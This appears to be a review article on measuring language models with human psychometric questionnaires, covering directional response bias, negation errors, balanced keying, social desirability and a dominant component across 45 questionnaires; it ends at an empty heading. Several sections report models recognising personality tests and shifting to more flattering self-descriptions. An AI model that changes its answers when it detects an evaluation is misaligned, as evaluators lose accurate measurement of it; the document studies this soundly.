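Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires as 100 real Lithuanian employees, using each person's profile. On scales with both forward- and reverse-keyed items, answers to the two kinds correlated negatively in all 31 models they checked, as they do in people. This doesn't contradict Meyer and colleagues, because a lean that is the same for every persona doesn't affect the correlation, and the profiles provide plenty of variation in the traits.

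The models in that study agreed with items more than the employees did, but by an average of only 0.24 human standard deviations, ranging from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite. Even so, related subscales were less distinct in the models' data, where 67% of subscale pairs failed a common test of discriminant validity, compared with 33% in the human data. Something other than agreement must have made the subscales less distinct.

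### Is it a bias towards agreeing?

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reported early evidence of acquiescence in language models. The study gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared their answers with those of about a million people. It measured "agree bias" by subtracting the score on reverse-keyed items from the score on forward-keyed items, which gives twice the bias in the response model above. Agree bias was close to zero for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, so GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rated their agreement about three quarters of a point too high on every item. GPT-4's agree bias was higher than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

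Meyer and colleagues found that some models in the larger panel lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement. They conclude that the bias is neither ordinary acquiescence nor a by-product of sycophancy, since either should push every model the same way. The name "agree bias" was natural for three models that all lean the same way, but it doesn't fit these results.

That argument rules out a bias in the same direction across all models, but post-training could still play a part, since developers train their models differently and the side effects could differ too. Individual models could also differ in acquiescence, as people do, with some habitually agreeing and others habitually disagreeing. When looking for a method factor, a two-sided bias is a bigger concern than a uniform one, because only the two-sided bias spreads the models out.

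The direction of the bias also varies between models on yes/no questions with correct answers. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from premises containing words such as "probably" and "might". They measured each model's lean as its accuracy when "yes" was correct minus its accuracy when "no" was correct. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no", with values from +.84 to −.66. The direction varied even within the Qwen3 family, which scored +.84 at 0.6 billion parameters, −.57 at 4 billion, +.28 at 8 billion and −.17 at 32 billion.

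Studies that looked specifically for human-style acquiescence have had trouble finding it. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) rewrote 176 survey questions so that a choice between two views became "Wouldn't you agree that…?", and tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. Unlike people, the models did not reliably shift towards agreement. Their answers also changed significantly when the questions contained typing errors, which do not change people's answers.

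In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) had five models classify passages from legal texts, first by choosing between two neutral options, such as "Valid" and "Void", and then by answering yes/no questions, such as "Is this clause valid?" In English, all five chose the second option more often when it was worded as "no", by 31% to 203%. When the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", four of the five still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second neutral option. Braun concluded that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means disagreeing or agreeing. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

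The second half of that conclusion is less secure than the first. When the question asks whether the model disagrees that a clause is valid, "no" means that the clause is valid, so "no" answers should be compared with choices of the first option in the neutral question. All five models said "no" less often than they had chosen that option. The "agree" and "disagree" questions can also be checked together. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of each pair, so half its answers should be "yes". In Braun's English data the share was 60% to 65% for four of the models and 49% for GPT-4o, so by this measure four of the five lean towards "yes". Both results can be right, because the neutral question always named the same option first, which may have led the models to choose it too often.

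*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) explains why the direction of the bias is so hard to determine. In a yes/no question, a model may favor a word, a position on the page, or affirming whatever the question proposes, and all three lead to the same answer. Huang separated them by asking ten recent models about moral dilemmas in many equivalent forms. These varied whether the question said "approve" or "oppose" and which answer came first, and some replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

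Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall lean, −.91 on a scale where −1 means answering "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" every time. Of this, −.70 came from avoiding the word "yes" and −.21 from preferring the option printed last. When the options had neutral labels, the model had no measurable preference for rejecting what the question proposed.

GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, showed the opposite. Its overall yes/no lean was only −.08, so it would have passed an ordinary test with opposed questions. But with neutral labels it leaned by +.42 towards affirming, meaning that it tended to approve when asked if it approved and oppose when asked if it opposed. This is the closest thing in these studies to agreement bias in the everyday sense. The yes/no format hid it because a pull away from the word "yes" can cancel a pull towards affirming.

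The bias in Meyer and colleagues' response model combines several such tendencies. A language model may answer 4 or 5 too often because it favours high numbers, the word "agree", the end of a list, or agreement itself, and the two means F and R don't distinguish these causes. Reversing the response scale for every item doesn't identify the source either, because any steady bias makes unbalanced scales look consistent. "Directional response bias" is therefore the safer term, and "acquiescence" should be reserved for cases where a study has shown that the model favours agreement itself.

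### Misread negation

The positive correlations could instead arise because language models often handle negation badly. Many reverse-keyed items contain a negation, as in "I do not worry about things", and a model that overlooked the "not" would answer the item as if it were forward-keyed.

This would make a real trait look like bias. A model with a trait level of 4 and no bias should average 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones. If it misses every negation, it averages 4 on both, and the formulas return a trait of 3 and a bias of +1. In a group of such models that differed only in the trait, the two means would show a strong positive correlation.

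Meyer and colleagues checked this by recalculating the correlations using only the reverse-keyed items that contain no negation. The five values changed by −.03 to +.08. One of their impulsiveness questionnaires has an explicit negation in only one of its 30 items, so misread negation can't explain its results. Hasan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after leaving out all the negated questions. Their ranking of models by the worse of the two accuracies hardly changed (r = .90), and the most lopsided models stayed at the bottom.

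Negation still causes errors. When Hasan and colleagues asked "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that…?", models were right 52.3% of the time. With "not correct" or "not valid", accuracy was 33.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. Part of the reason may be that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement. Reversing questionnaire items by inserting "not" to control for acquiescence therefore risks introducing another error.

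A model can also misunderstand an opposite that contains no "not", which the check on negation-free items would miss. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) tested this with simulated people who rated themselves on 342 pairs of opposite adjectives. They answered 83% of the pairs with strong consistency, so they are unlikely to misunderstand opposites in general. The worst pair was "derogatory" and the archaic "underogatory". Over 80% rejected both words, apparently because they did not know the second. Some endorsed both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable", taking the first to mean open to new ideas and the second to mean steadfast. Endorsing both looks like acquiescence, although each answer makes sense by itself.

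### What balanced keying repairs

When a scale has equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, a bias that adds the same amount to every answer cancels out of the mean score and no longer creates correlations between the scores for different traits. Balancing the items takes little effort and works whatever the source of the bias, as long as the bias is equally strong on both kinds of item.

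Researchers need to know how an unbalanced test is keyed to judge whether a tendency to agree exaggerates or understates a finding. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) notes that the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire for measuring models' politics, is not balanced, and reports a tendency to agree among six leading models. The imbalance works against the usual finding that models score on the left, so correcting it would strengthen that finding.

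On a balanced scale, a model that answers 5 to everything scores 3, and so does a model with a moderate level of the trait and no bias. Only the second score measures the trait, because the first model's answers contain no information about it. Researchers should report the bias estimate next to the trait score to distinguish these cases, since it is +2 for the first model and 0 for the second.

The ends of the scale cause a related error. A model with a trait level of 4.5 and a bias of +1 would average 5.5 on the forward-keyed items, but the scale stops at 5. Its reverse-keyed average is 2.5, so the formulas give a trait level of 4.25 instead of 4.5. Strong biases can therefore pull extreme scores towards the middle even when the items are balanced, which makes models look more alike than they are.

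Using equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items also fails to remove a bias that is stronger on one kind of item. If the bias is +1 on forward-keyed items and +0.4 on reverse-keyed ones, half of the difference, 0.3, stays in the score. Huang's results suggest that this could be common. The models' bias was large on dilemmas where they had almost no preference and disappeared where they had a clear one. If a model has firm answers to the reverse-keyed items and none to the forward-keyed ones, equal numbers of each won't cancel the bias.

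Balancing the scores also leaves the bias in individual answers. A factor analysis of single items can still find a bias factor, and reverse-scoring only changes the sign of its loadings on half the items. Reverse-keyed items also cannot cancel response habits that favour neither end of the scale. For example, the models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested chose the midpoint more often and the extremes less often than people did, and their answers varied less from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.79 points, against 1.19 for people).

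Good reverse-keyed items are hard to write, and even in people the balanced instruments were somewhat less consistent. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier method, which keeps the items but reverses the response scale for half of them, so that a high number means "disagree". Nobody has tested it yet. It should cancel a preference for high numbers or for the last option, but a model biased toward the word "agree" could still choose it wherever it appears on the scale. The method would therefore have to be checked against items with reversed content.

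Neither method touches socially desirable responding, which stays in the trait estimate.

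## Social desirability in questionnaire answers

The usual explanation for flattering answers from language models is that a model recognises a personality test and gives likeable answers because post-training rewarded them. Scores then move in the favoured direction on every trait, rising on agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and falling on neuroticism. Researchers have measured both the recognition and the change in scores, and some experimental evidence indicates that recognition causes the change, but the role of post-training is mostly inferred.

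### More questions, more flattering answers

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) reported the first systematic evidence in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied the number of items in each prompt. They ran each batch in a fresh session, so the model never saw its earlier answers. A stable trait should produce the same score whatever the batch size, but GPT-4's scores changed a great deal.

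| | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change is 1.20 standard deviations, enough to take a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile.

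To test whether recognition was the trigger, the researchers asked the models where a few randomly chosen items came from. With five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. The researchers also told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. Its answers then moved towards the favoured poles even with a single item in the prompt, by about as much as when it saw five items. This is the best evidence that recognition matters, because the prompt stayed short. It doesn't prove that a model shown a long list of items concludes that it is taking a personality survey without being asked or told.

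Recognition alone doesn't determine the size of the shift. Going from one item to ten shifted scores by 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.18 for Llama 2, the smallest shift. Within each developer's range, the larger or newer model shifted more. This pattern doesn't hold across developers, since GPT-4 shifted more than Claude 3 Opus despite being older.

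Unlike the average shift, these differences between models could produce a method factor if the same models shift most on every trait.

Salecha and colleagues also checked whether the models were agreeing with items more as the batches grew. GPT-4's scores moved by 0.76 points on average when agreeing with any item meant more of the trait, and by 0.37 when every item was reversed. A growing tendency to agree would push scores on the two versions in opposite directions, so the average of the two figures, about 0.57 points, is an estimate of the shift due to desirability. The true figure may be higher, because the reversed items contained negations, which models often misread. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

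### Newer models

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, ran a similar comparison on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1. The models answered four health questionnaires as "a random member of the public", seeing either one item per request or the whole questionnaire at once. Seeing the whole questionnaire produced healthier answers in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire. For example, GPT-4o's depression score fell from 13.5 to 7.3 out of 27.

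Both exceptions involved alcohol. GPT-4o's answers barely changed, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw the whole questionnaire. Yet GPT-4o mini had the largest shifts on anxiety and depression, at 2.4 and 3.4 human standard deviations, while o1 had the smallest shifts on those two scales and the largest on alcohol. If a single desirability factor explained the shifts, the same models would shift most on every scale. They did not, although four models are too few for a firm conclusion.

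O'Malley did not test whether the models recognised the questionnaires, and notes that a longer prompt could change the answers in other ways. It might make their tone more clinical, or the mixture of items might pull them towards the midpoint.

Many studies present items one at a time, which should weaken the trigger but may not remove it. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) showed 21 models single items and asked which trait or value each item measured. The average F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was .94, and GPT-5 scored 1.00. Guessing would give about .20 on a Big Five questionnaire.

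GPT-5 can fake a questionnaire profile on request. When Han and colleagues told it which score to aim for on an item, it missed by 0.10 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7. The result does not show that GPT-5 fakes a profile without being asked.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) rewrote questionnaire items to make them harder to recognise. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. In eight open-weight models, the share of variation in item scores explained by the Big Five traits fell from 49% to 24%. On a questionnaire about values, the share explained fell less, from 53% to 43%, and the drop was not statistically significant. Obvious wording therefore accounts for some of the consistency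 in the models' Big Five answers, although a rewritten item may also measure the trait less well.

The same researchers compared four base models, which had only learned to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning, a part of post-training, raised scores on traits and values that benefit others in 11 of 12 comparisons. It also raised the share of the variation in answers explained by the value an item measures, from 42% to 61%. That increase disappeared with the rewritten items. This result links post-training to recognition more directly than any other here, but the researchers found no consistent effect of this kind on the Big Five questionnaire.

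*The Personality Illusion* also reports that post-trained models score higher on openness, agreeableness and self-regulation and lower on neuroticism. Neither comparison separates the effect of rewarding likeable replies from the other effects of post-training. Johannes Eichstaedt, who worked on the 2024 study, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) that training on human feedback is a likely source of the bias. Aadesh Salecha, in the same piece, thinks the bias is hard to attribute to any one phase of training.

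Favourable scores persist in later models, except on extraversion. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports GPT-5's average scores over 20 runs of a Big Five questionnaire. Relative to a human sample, GPT-5 was 1.6 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness, 1.1 higher on openness, 0.8 higher on agreeableness and 1.1 lower on neuroticism. Its extraversion score was almost exactly the human average. A general tendency to give favourable answers should have raised that score too, unless something else lowered it.

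### Measuring the bias with known characters

A high score is a distortion only if the true score is lower, so Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had models play characters whose true scores the researchers had chosen. They generated 50 personas with random Big Five trait levels, keeping the correlations between traits that studies find in people. They described each persona with one sentence per trait, using words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to convey the level.

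Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as every persona under two instructions, one to be as honest as possible and one to make a really good impression. They also answered in two formats. In the first, they rated 60 statements one by one on a seven-point scale. In the second, they saw the same statements in 30 pairs and indicated which of the two described them better and by how much.

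The researchers estimated trait levels with item response theory, a family of statistical models that allows some statements to reveal more about a trait than others. For each persona and trait, the shift is the estimate under the good-impression instruction minus the estimate under the honest one, with the sign reversed for neuroticism. The size of the bias is then

d = average shift across personas / standard deviation of the shifts.

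If agreeableness rises by 0.6 on average and the rises have a standard deviation of 0.4, d is 1.5. A small rise also gives a large d if it is nearly the same for every persona. The 2024 study uses human standard deviations instead, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

With single ratings, every model moved towards the favoured pole on all five traits. The experiment measures how far models can distort a profile on request, not how far they do so by default. A model that shifted its answers equally towards the favoured pole under both instructions would have a d of zero.

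### Choosing between equally desirable statements

The pairs were meant to stop models from flattering themselves by choosing the more desirable statement. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first rated how desirable each statement would be in an adult, from 1 to 9. Each model rated every statement 30 times, and the researchers averaged the 60 ratings. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs, each joining statements about two different traits. It first minimised the largest gap in desirability within any pair, then the sum of the squared gaps. Every trait had to appear in 12 pairs and every combination of two traits in three. The largest gap was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03.

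One pair consists of "Get chores done right away" (conscientiousness) and "Make friends easily" (extraversion), both rated 8.07 for desirability. Suppose that, to a model answering honestly as a diligent but shy persona, the first statement has an appeal of +1.5 and the second −1.0, a difference of 2.5. If trying to impress adds half a point of appeal for every point of desirability, both statements gain about 4.0, giving 5.5 and 3.0, and the difference is still 2.5. If the model had rated the statements separately, both ratings would have risen, and the persona would have looked more diligent and more sociable than it is.

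An unmatched pair does not give this protection. "Don't talk a lot" has a desirability of only 4.98. If its fit to the shy persona is +1.0, an honest respondent prefers the chores statement by 0.5. Trying to impress raises that preference to about 2.0, because it adds more to the chores statement than to "Don't talk a lot".

The matched pairs reduced the bias in all nine models. Most models had an average d above 0.5 with single ratings. With pairs, d typically fell to 0.5 or less and was close to zero for many combinations of model and trait, though some models kept a noticeable bias. Okada and colleagues also correlated the traits estimated from the honest answers with the traits they had assigned. Single ratings often recovered the assigned profiles better, but with pairs most models still reached a correlation of at least .50.

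Some of the drop in d may be an artefact, because thirty answers give noisier estimates than sixty, and noise increases the standard deviation in the denominator. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the average honest and flattering profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also came much closer together.

The matching makes a general factor hard to measure. In all 30 pairs, both statements describe the favoured end of their traits or both describe the unfavoured end. The scoring model assumes that a choice depends on the difference between the two statements' appeal, and that each statement's appeal depends on the respondent's level of its trait. If all five traits move equally towards their favoured poles, both statements gain or lose appeal together and the answer hardly changes, unless one statement reflects its trait much more strongly than the other. The pairs therefore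 measure how a respondent's traits differ from one another but reveal little about their common level.

The pairs measure differences between traits but not their common level, which limits how well they can recover a profile. With neuroticism reversed, the personas' traits correlate at .31 on average, so the scores from even a perfect test of these differences would correlate at only about .74 with the assigned traits.

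### Whose standards of desirability?

Two of the nine respondents also supplied the desirability ratings. This doesn't undermine the matching for those two models and may improve it, because a bias toward desirable answers cancels out when the respondent finds both statements in a pair equally desirable. The pairs may work less well for a respondent with other standards, such as a person or a model with different post-training. The two raters' close agreement (r = .993) can't rule this out, since they may share the same unusual standards.

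The researchers compared both models' ratings with human ratings of 100 adjectives and found a correlation of .95 for each model. The adjectives range from very bad to very good, so telling the extremes apart is enough to produce a strong correlation. Matching statements in pairs needs much finer agreement. The 60 statements have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points in desirability. If the correlation were also .95 for them, human ratings would typically differ by about 0.9 points from what the models' ratings predict, which is five times the largest gap within a pair. Part of that difference would be noise in the human ratings.

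The rating scale also has a ceiling. "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both scored 9.00, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a model treats one as more desirable. The raters judged what is desirable in a human adult, while a model answering as itself may follow an ideal for assistants, where respect for others could matter more than composure.

### Could the favourable answers be accurate?

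A model trained to be considerate may be right when it agrees that it respects others, in which case its high score reflects successful training, not bias. Researchers can check a persona's answers against its assigned profile. If they made a character disagreeable, a high agreeableness score is wrong. They can't check a model's default character this way because nobody has assigned it a profile.

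The effect of batch size doesn't show which answers are accurate either. GPT-4 answered the same items differently when it saw them one at a time and when it saw twenty together, so at least one set of answers must be inaccurate, but it could be either. Its single-item scores lay between 2.87 and 3.64, near the midpoint of the scale, which is also where a respondent with little information might answer. Seeing twenty items may have made it clearer to the model what the questions were about, so that it described itself more accurately.

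The health questionnaires show that a more desirable answer can also be more accurate. The models' anxiety scores ranged from 13.0 to 15.8 with single items and from 7.6 to 10.1 with the whole questionnaire. The average in a large German sample was about 3. The models were playing a random member of the public, so the healthier answers were closer to the truth. Depression and lifestyle scores also moved towards the human averages. O'Malley treats these averages only as rough reference points, because the samples came from particular populations.

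Comparing questionnaires with replies to users provides evidence against the objection that instruction tuning really made the models more considerate. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce a set of prewritten replies to real user queries. To identify the traits and values each reply expressed, they used human raters who had completed personality and values questionnaires and rated how well the reply matched their own thinking. If tuning had made the models more considerate and the questionnaires had recorded this accurately, the considerate replies should also have become relatively more likely. Questionnaire scores rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but scores based on the replies rose in only seven and fell in five.

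People's own questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with, so the replies alone don't explain the lack of agreement in the models. But the researchers scored a fixed set of replies, and a model could show consideration in free writing in ways those replies don't capture. The result suggests that questionnaires overstate how much instruction tuning changed these open-weight models, but it doesn't show that the models' favourable scores are entirely false.

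Matched pairs can't distinguish a model whose default character is equally considerate, diligent and calm from one that only presents itself that way, because the two would give almost the same answers. The scores would not show the first model's high levels of these traits or the second model's socially desirable responding.

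## One dominant component across 45 questionnaires

Ratings of single statements can reveal a level that several traits share, which matched pairs hide. Plisiecki and colleagues collected such ratings from 50 language models on 45 human questionnaires. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variance in those scores. They think it mostly reflects whether a model describes itself as having an inner life. But models at the low end also tend to affirm good conduct, which is consistent with the assistant role. Models at the high end agree more with nearly all of the items that correlate most strongly with the component, which is consistent with directional bias.

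### From 1,411 items to one component

The models came from 16 providers and ranged from small open-weight models to GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The questionnaires covered personality, emotion, thinking styles, mental health, well-being and social attitudes. Each model received one item at a time and replied with a single number. The prompt did not specify whether to answer as a machine or as the sort of person who usually fills in such forms.

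The researchers first ran a factor analysis on each questionnaire, or a principal component analysis if the questionnaire had too many items for the number of models, and kept only each model's score on the first factor. This gave a table of 50 models by 45 scores. They replaced missing scores with zero, roughly the average score, and rescaled every column to the same variance. Then they ran a principal component analysis on the table.

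The second component explained 12.0% of the variance, far less than the first. If the 45 questionnaires were unrelated, the first component would explain about 8% of the variance by chance, so the questionnaires do have something in common. Scores from 32 of the 45 correlate above .50 with the first component.

Models from the same provider can have very different scores on this component. Its standard deviation is about 4.6 units (the square root of 47.1% of 45), and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro differ by nearly 12 units. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by a similar amount, and four xAI models range from −9.0 to +7.2. Plisiecki and colleagues take these gaps as a sign that post-training affects a model's score, though they did not vary the training themselves.

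### What the 47.1% describes

The figure applies to the questionnaire scores and much less to the raw answers. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reanalysed the same data item by item. Across 1,308 items, the first component explained 19.2% of the variance and the second 8.4%.

Random noise accounts for part of the difference. The models answered at temperature 1.0, and when the same item appeared twice, the two sets of answers correlated at about .53. Nearly half of the variance in a single answer is therefore noise, most of which averages out when a score combines many items. Excluding the noise from the total variance of the raw answers would raise the first component's share from 19.2% to roughly 35%.

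Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the first stage of the analysis, which discards information. The HEXACO inventory, for example, measures six personality traits with 100 items, but it enters the table as one number per model. If the same tendency is the largest source of differences in most questionnaires, the first factor will tend to follow it each time, and smaller differences on particular traits will be lost before the second stage. The 47.1% therefore measures how similar the main difference between models is across questionnaires, not how much of the total difference between models one dimension explains.

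Missing answers had the opposite effect. Only two models had complete profiles on COPE, a questionnaire about coping with stress, so the other 48 received a zero. Rescaling the column placed one of the two models five standard deviations above the average and the other five below. Since no two models in the panel differ by more than about 4.1 standard deviations on the component, its correlation with a column like this can't exceed about .41. COPE therefore probably lowered the 47.1% slightly. More generally, a model that refuses items about feelings probably belongs near the low end of the component, and filling its gaps with zeros moves it towards the middle.

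### The case for inner experience

Plisiecki and colleagues support their interpretation in three ways, starting with the wording of the items. They represented each item as a point in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together, and looked for the direction that best predicted how strongly items separate the models. In the first version of the paper, *The Pinocchio Dimension*, words for panic, nausea and trembling lay at one end, and words about manners and obeying rules at the other. Wording explained only 3.7% of the variation in the items' loadings on their own questionnaires' first factors, partly because the sign of a factor is arbitrary and can differ between questionnaires.

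When the researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between models in their answers to an item fell by about 61%. When they instead asked each model to answer about its own functional equivalent of the human state, the variance rose by about 20%. Items on which disagreement fell most under the human instruction also tended to lose more of their loading on the first factor (a rank correlation of −.215). This association held among items within the same questionnaire, so it isn't just a difference between emotional and unemotional questionnaires.

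These results are consistent with models differing in how much they claim an inner life, but the instruction to answer as a human also gives every model the same person to imitate, which could reduce disagreement from any source. For example, a model that favours one end of the scale when an item doesn't apply to it can instead answer as people usually do. The items on which disagreement fell most include some about mental imagery and inner speech, but also "Is persistent, works until the task is finished" and "How I dress is important to me".

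The size of the fall also depends heavily on wording. When Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues measured it again, the new values correlated with the old ones at .54 for the same sentences, .39 for paraphrases, and only .11 for new statements about the same aspect of experience or behaviour. If the fall measured how much an item demands inner experience, it should carry over better to new wording.

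Human ratings provide the most direct evidence. Three psychology students rated items on six seven-point scales without seeing any model answers, and the researchers could match 289 of the items to their correlations with the component. The table shows how well each rating predicts those correlations with the other five held constant. Ratings and correlations are both in standard deviations. An agreement of 1 means the raters agreed perfectly, and 0 means they agreed no more than by chance.

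| Rating of the item | Coefficient (β) | 95% interval | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner-life content | +.233 | +.054 to +.413 | .65 |
| Observable behaviour | −.093 | −.257 to +.072 | .68 |
| Beliefs about others or the world | +.036 | −.126 to +.199 | .48 |
| Dependence on a human body or social life | −.011 | −.127 to +.106 | .10 |
| Pleasantness | +.033 | −.119 to +.184 | .78 |
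| Social desirability | −.406 | −.653 to −.159 | .73 |

High-scoring models tend to give higher answers to items about inner life and lower answers to items that would make a person look good. Desirability has the larger coefficient, which counts against an explanation based on inner experience alone. The six ratings together explain 22.1% of the variation between items.

### How far the component matches the assistant role

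The two clear coefficients in the table fit the assistant role, in which a model denies having feelings and affirms good conduct. A model in that role should also deny anything that requires a human body or life history. The raters also scored items for this requirement, and its coefficient is close to zero. But the raters hardly agreed with one another on these scores, so the result is weak evidence either way.

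Plisiecki and colleagues describe the component as a model's learned stance towards its own nature, and they mention training that discourages claims of experience as one possible cause. They do not equate it with the assistant role because their evidence is correlational. All the data are questionnaire answers, and the study did not measure how assistant-like each model is in other settings or how a model's answers change with training. The researchers also treat the analysis of the human ratings as exploratory and propose controlled fine-tuning experiments to test the cause.

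The follow-up gives a stronger reason for caution. In the raw answers, two components reappeared across random halves of the panel, but a third did not. After rotation, one axis (A) covered distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions such as gaining power. The other (B) covered warmth, absorption in stories, inner dialogue and a sense of meaning. The two axes were nearly unrelated across the 50 models (r = .13).

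A model can therefore deny distress while claiming a rich and pleasant inner life. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues score the models from 0 to 1 on both axes, and by these scores the two large gaps between sibling models are of different kinds.

| | A: distress and flaws | B: warmth and meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .31 | .79 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | .09 | .48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .53 | .82 |
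| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .09 | .86 |

GPT-5.4 Pro scores lower than GPT-5.4 on everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores as low as its sibling model on distress, but slightly higher on warmth and meaning.

The follow-up also compared 67 base models with their post-trained versions. B rose in 62 of the pairs, by .20 on average, while A rose by an average of only .04, with large increases in some pairs and large decreases in others. If post-training teaches the assistant role, that role includes claiming a warm inner life.

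That makes the original component a poor measure of assistant-likeness. A closely related score (correlated with the component at .86) rises with both A (.79) and B (.64). A typical assistant would deny distress, which lowers its score, and claim warmth, which raises it, so it would score somewhere in the middle. The lowest-scoring models both deny distress and hold back pleasant claims.

### Which way the response scales run

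The items with the strongest negative correlations with the component include a statement about often being lonely for lack of close friends to confide in, and "I feel worried when I think I have done poorly at something important". "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" is among the items with the strongest positive correlations. It is hard to see why a model that reports overwhelming emotions should be less inclined to report worry or loneliness.

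The likely explanation is the direction of the response scales. Nine of the ten strongest negative items come from two questionnaires, the Psychological Well-Being Scales and the BIS/BAS scales, which measure sensitivity to threat and reward. On the first, 1 means "strongly agree". On the standard BIS/BAS form, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, a negative correlation on either questionnaire means that high-scoring models agree more with the item, and high scorers agree more with 19 of the 20 strongest items overall. The exception is "I usually remain calm without getting frustrated when things are not going smoothly."

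Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues found the same problem in their reanalysis. The direction of a questionnaire's scale predicted its items' average loadings on the second component at .54, and near-synonyms fell at opposite ends of that component. The relation disappeared when they recoded every answer so that a higher number meant more agreement.

Recoding leaves the 47.1% and the models' positions unchanged, because reversing a questionnaire's scale only changes the sign of its column. But it undermines the contrast that the first version of the paper drew between inner experience and outward reactions, since most of the "reactive" items came from BIS/BAS. The coefficients for the human ratings also depend on the sign of each item's correlation, so they need to be recalculated with the recoded answers.

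Once recoded, the strongest items look much like the result of a general tendency to agree, and the questionnaires make this hard to rule out. Among the items that clearly belong to axis A, agreement counts towards distress in 226 and against it in only 14, so a score based on them would retain almost all of any bias towards agreeing or disagreeing. A model's position on the axis also correlates at .89 with its acquiescence.

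Two findings suggest that a tendency to agree is not the whole explanation. A bias that ignored content would not favour undesirable items over desirable ones, though the coefficient of −.406 may change with recoding. The typical-human condition gives better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 12 models lowest on axis A endorsed distress items at .07 when answering as themselves and at .41 when simulating a person, while the 12 highest models barely changed (.54 to .55). A fixed tendency to disagree should have persisted when the models simulated a person. Response bias could still explain the result if models lean towards one end of the scale only when they have no clear answer.

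### A questionnaire about nothing

The Gavagai scale, one of the 45 questionnaires, could help to separate these accounts because its key word has no meaning. It is a questionnaire about whether intelligence can change, with "intelligence" replaced by an invented word, as in "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are." *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes an earlier study in which people's answers to these items had an alpha of .91, formed two correlated factors and correlated at .41 with answers to the original questionnaire.

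For language models, the scale can serve as a negative control, a measure that should be unrelated to the component if the proposed explanation is right. Being gavagai is neither a feeling nor a virtue, so a model's willingness to claim an inner life should have little effect on its answers. A tendency to choose high numbers or the word "agree" should still affect them fully.

Plisiecki and colleagues report that 45 of the 50 models completed all eight items and that the answers formed two factors, the first explaining 27.9% of the variance. So the models' answers to nonsense items have some structure, as people's do, but this doesn't show where the structure comes from. An item with an invented word is still a meaningful sentence about whether people can change, and a model may have a consistent view on that.

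The paper does not give the correlation between the Gavagai answers and the main component, which would be informative. That correlation should use each model's average raw answer to all eight items rather than the first factor, which might separate statements that people can change from statements they can't. A strong correlation would be hard to explain by inner experience. A correlation near zero would be weaker evidence against directional bias, since eight noisy answers measure a bias poorly.

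### One factor, two factors or different models?

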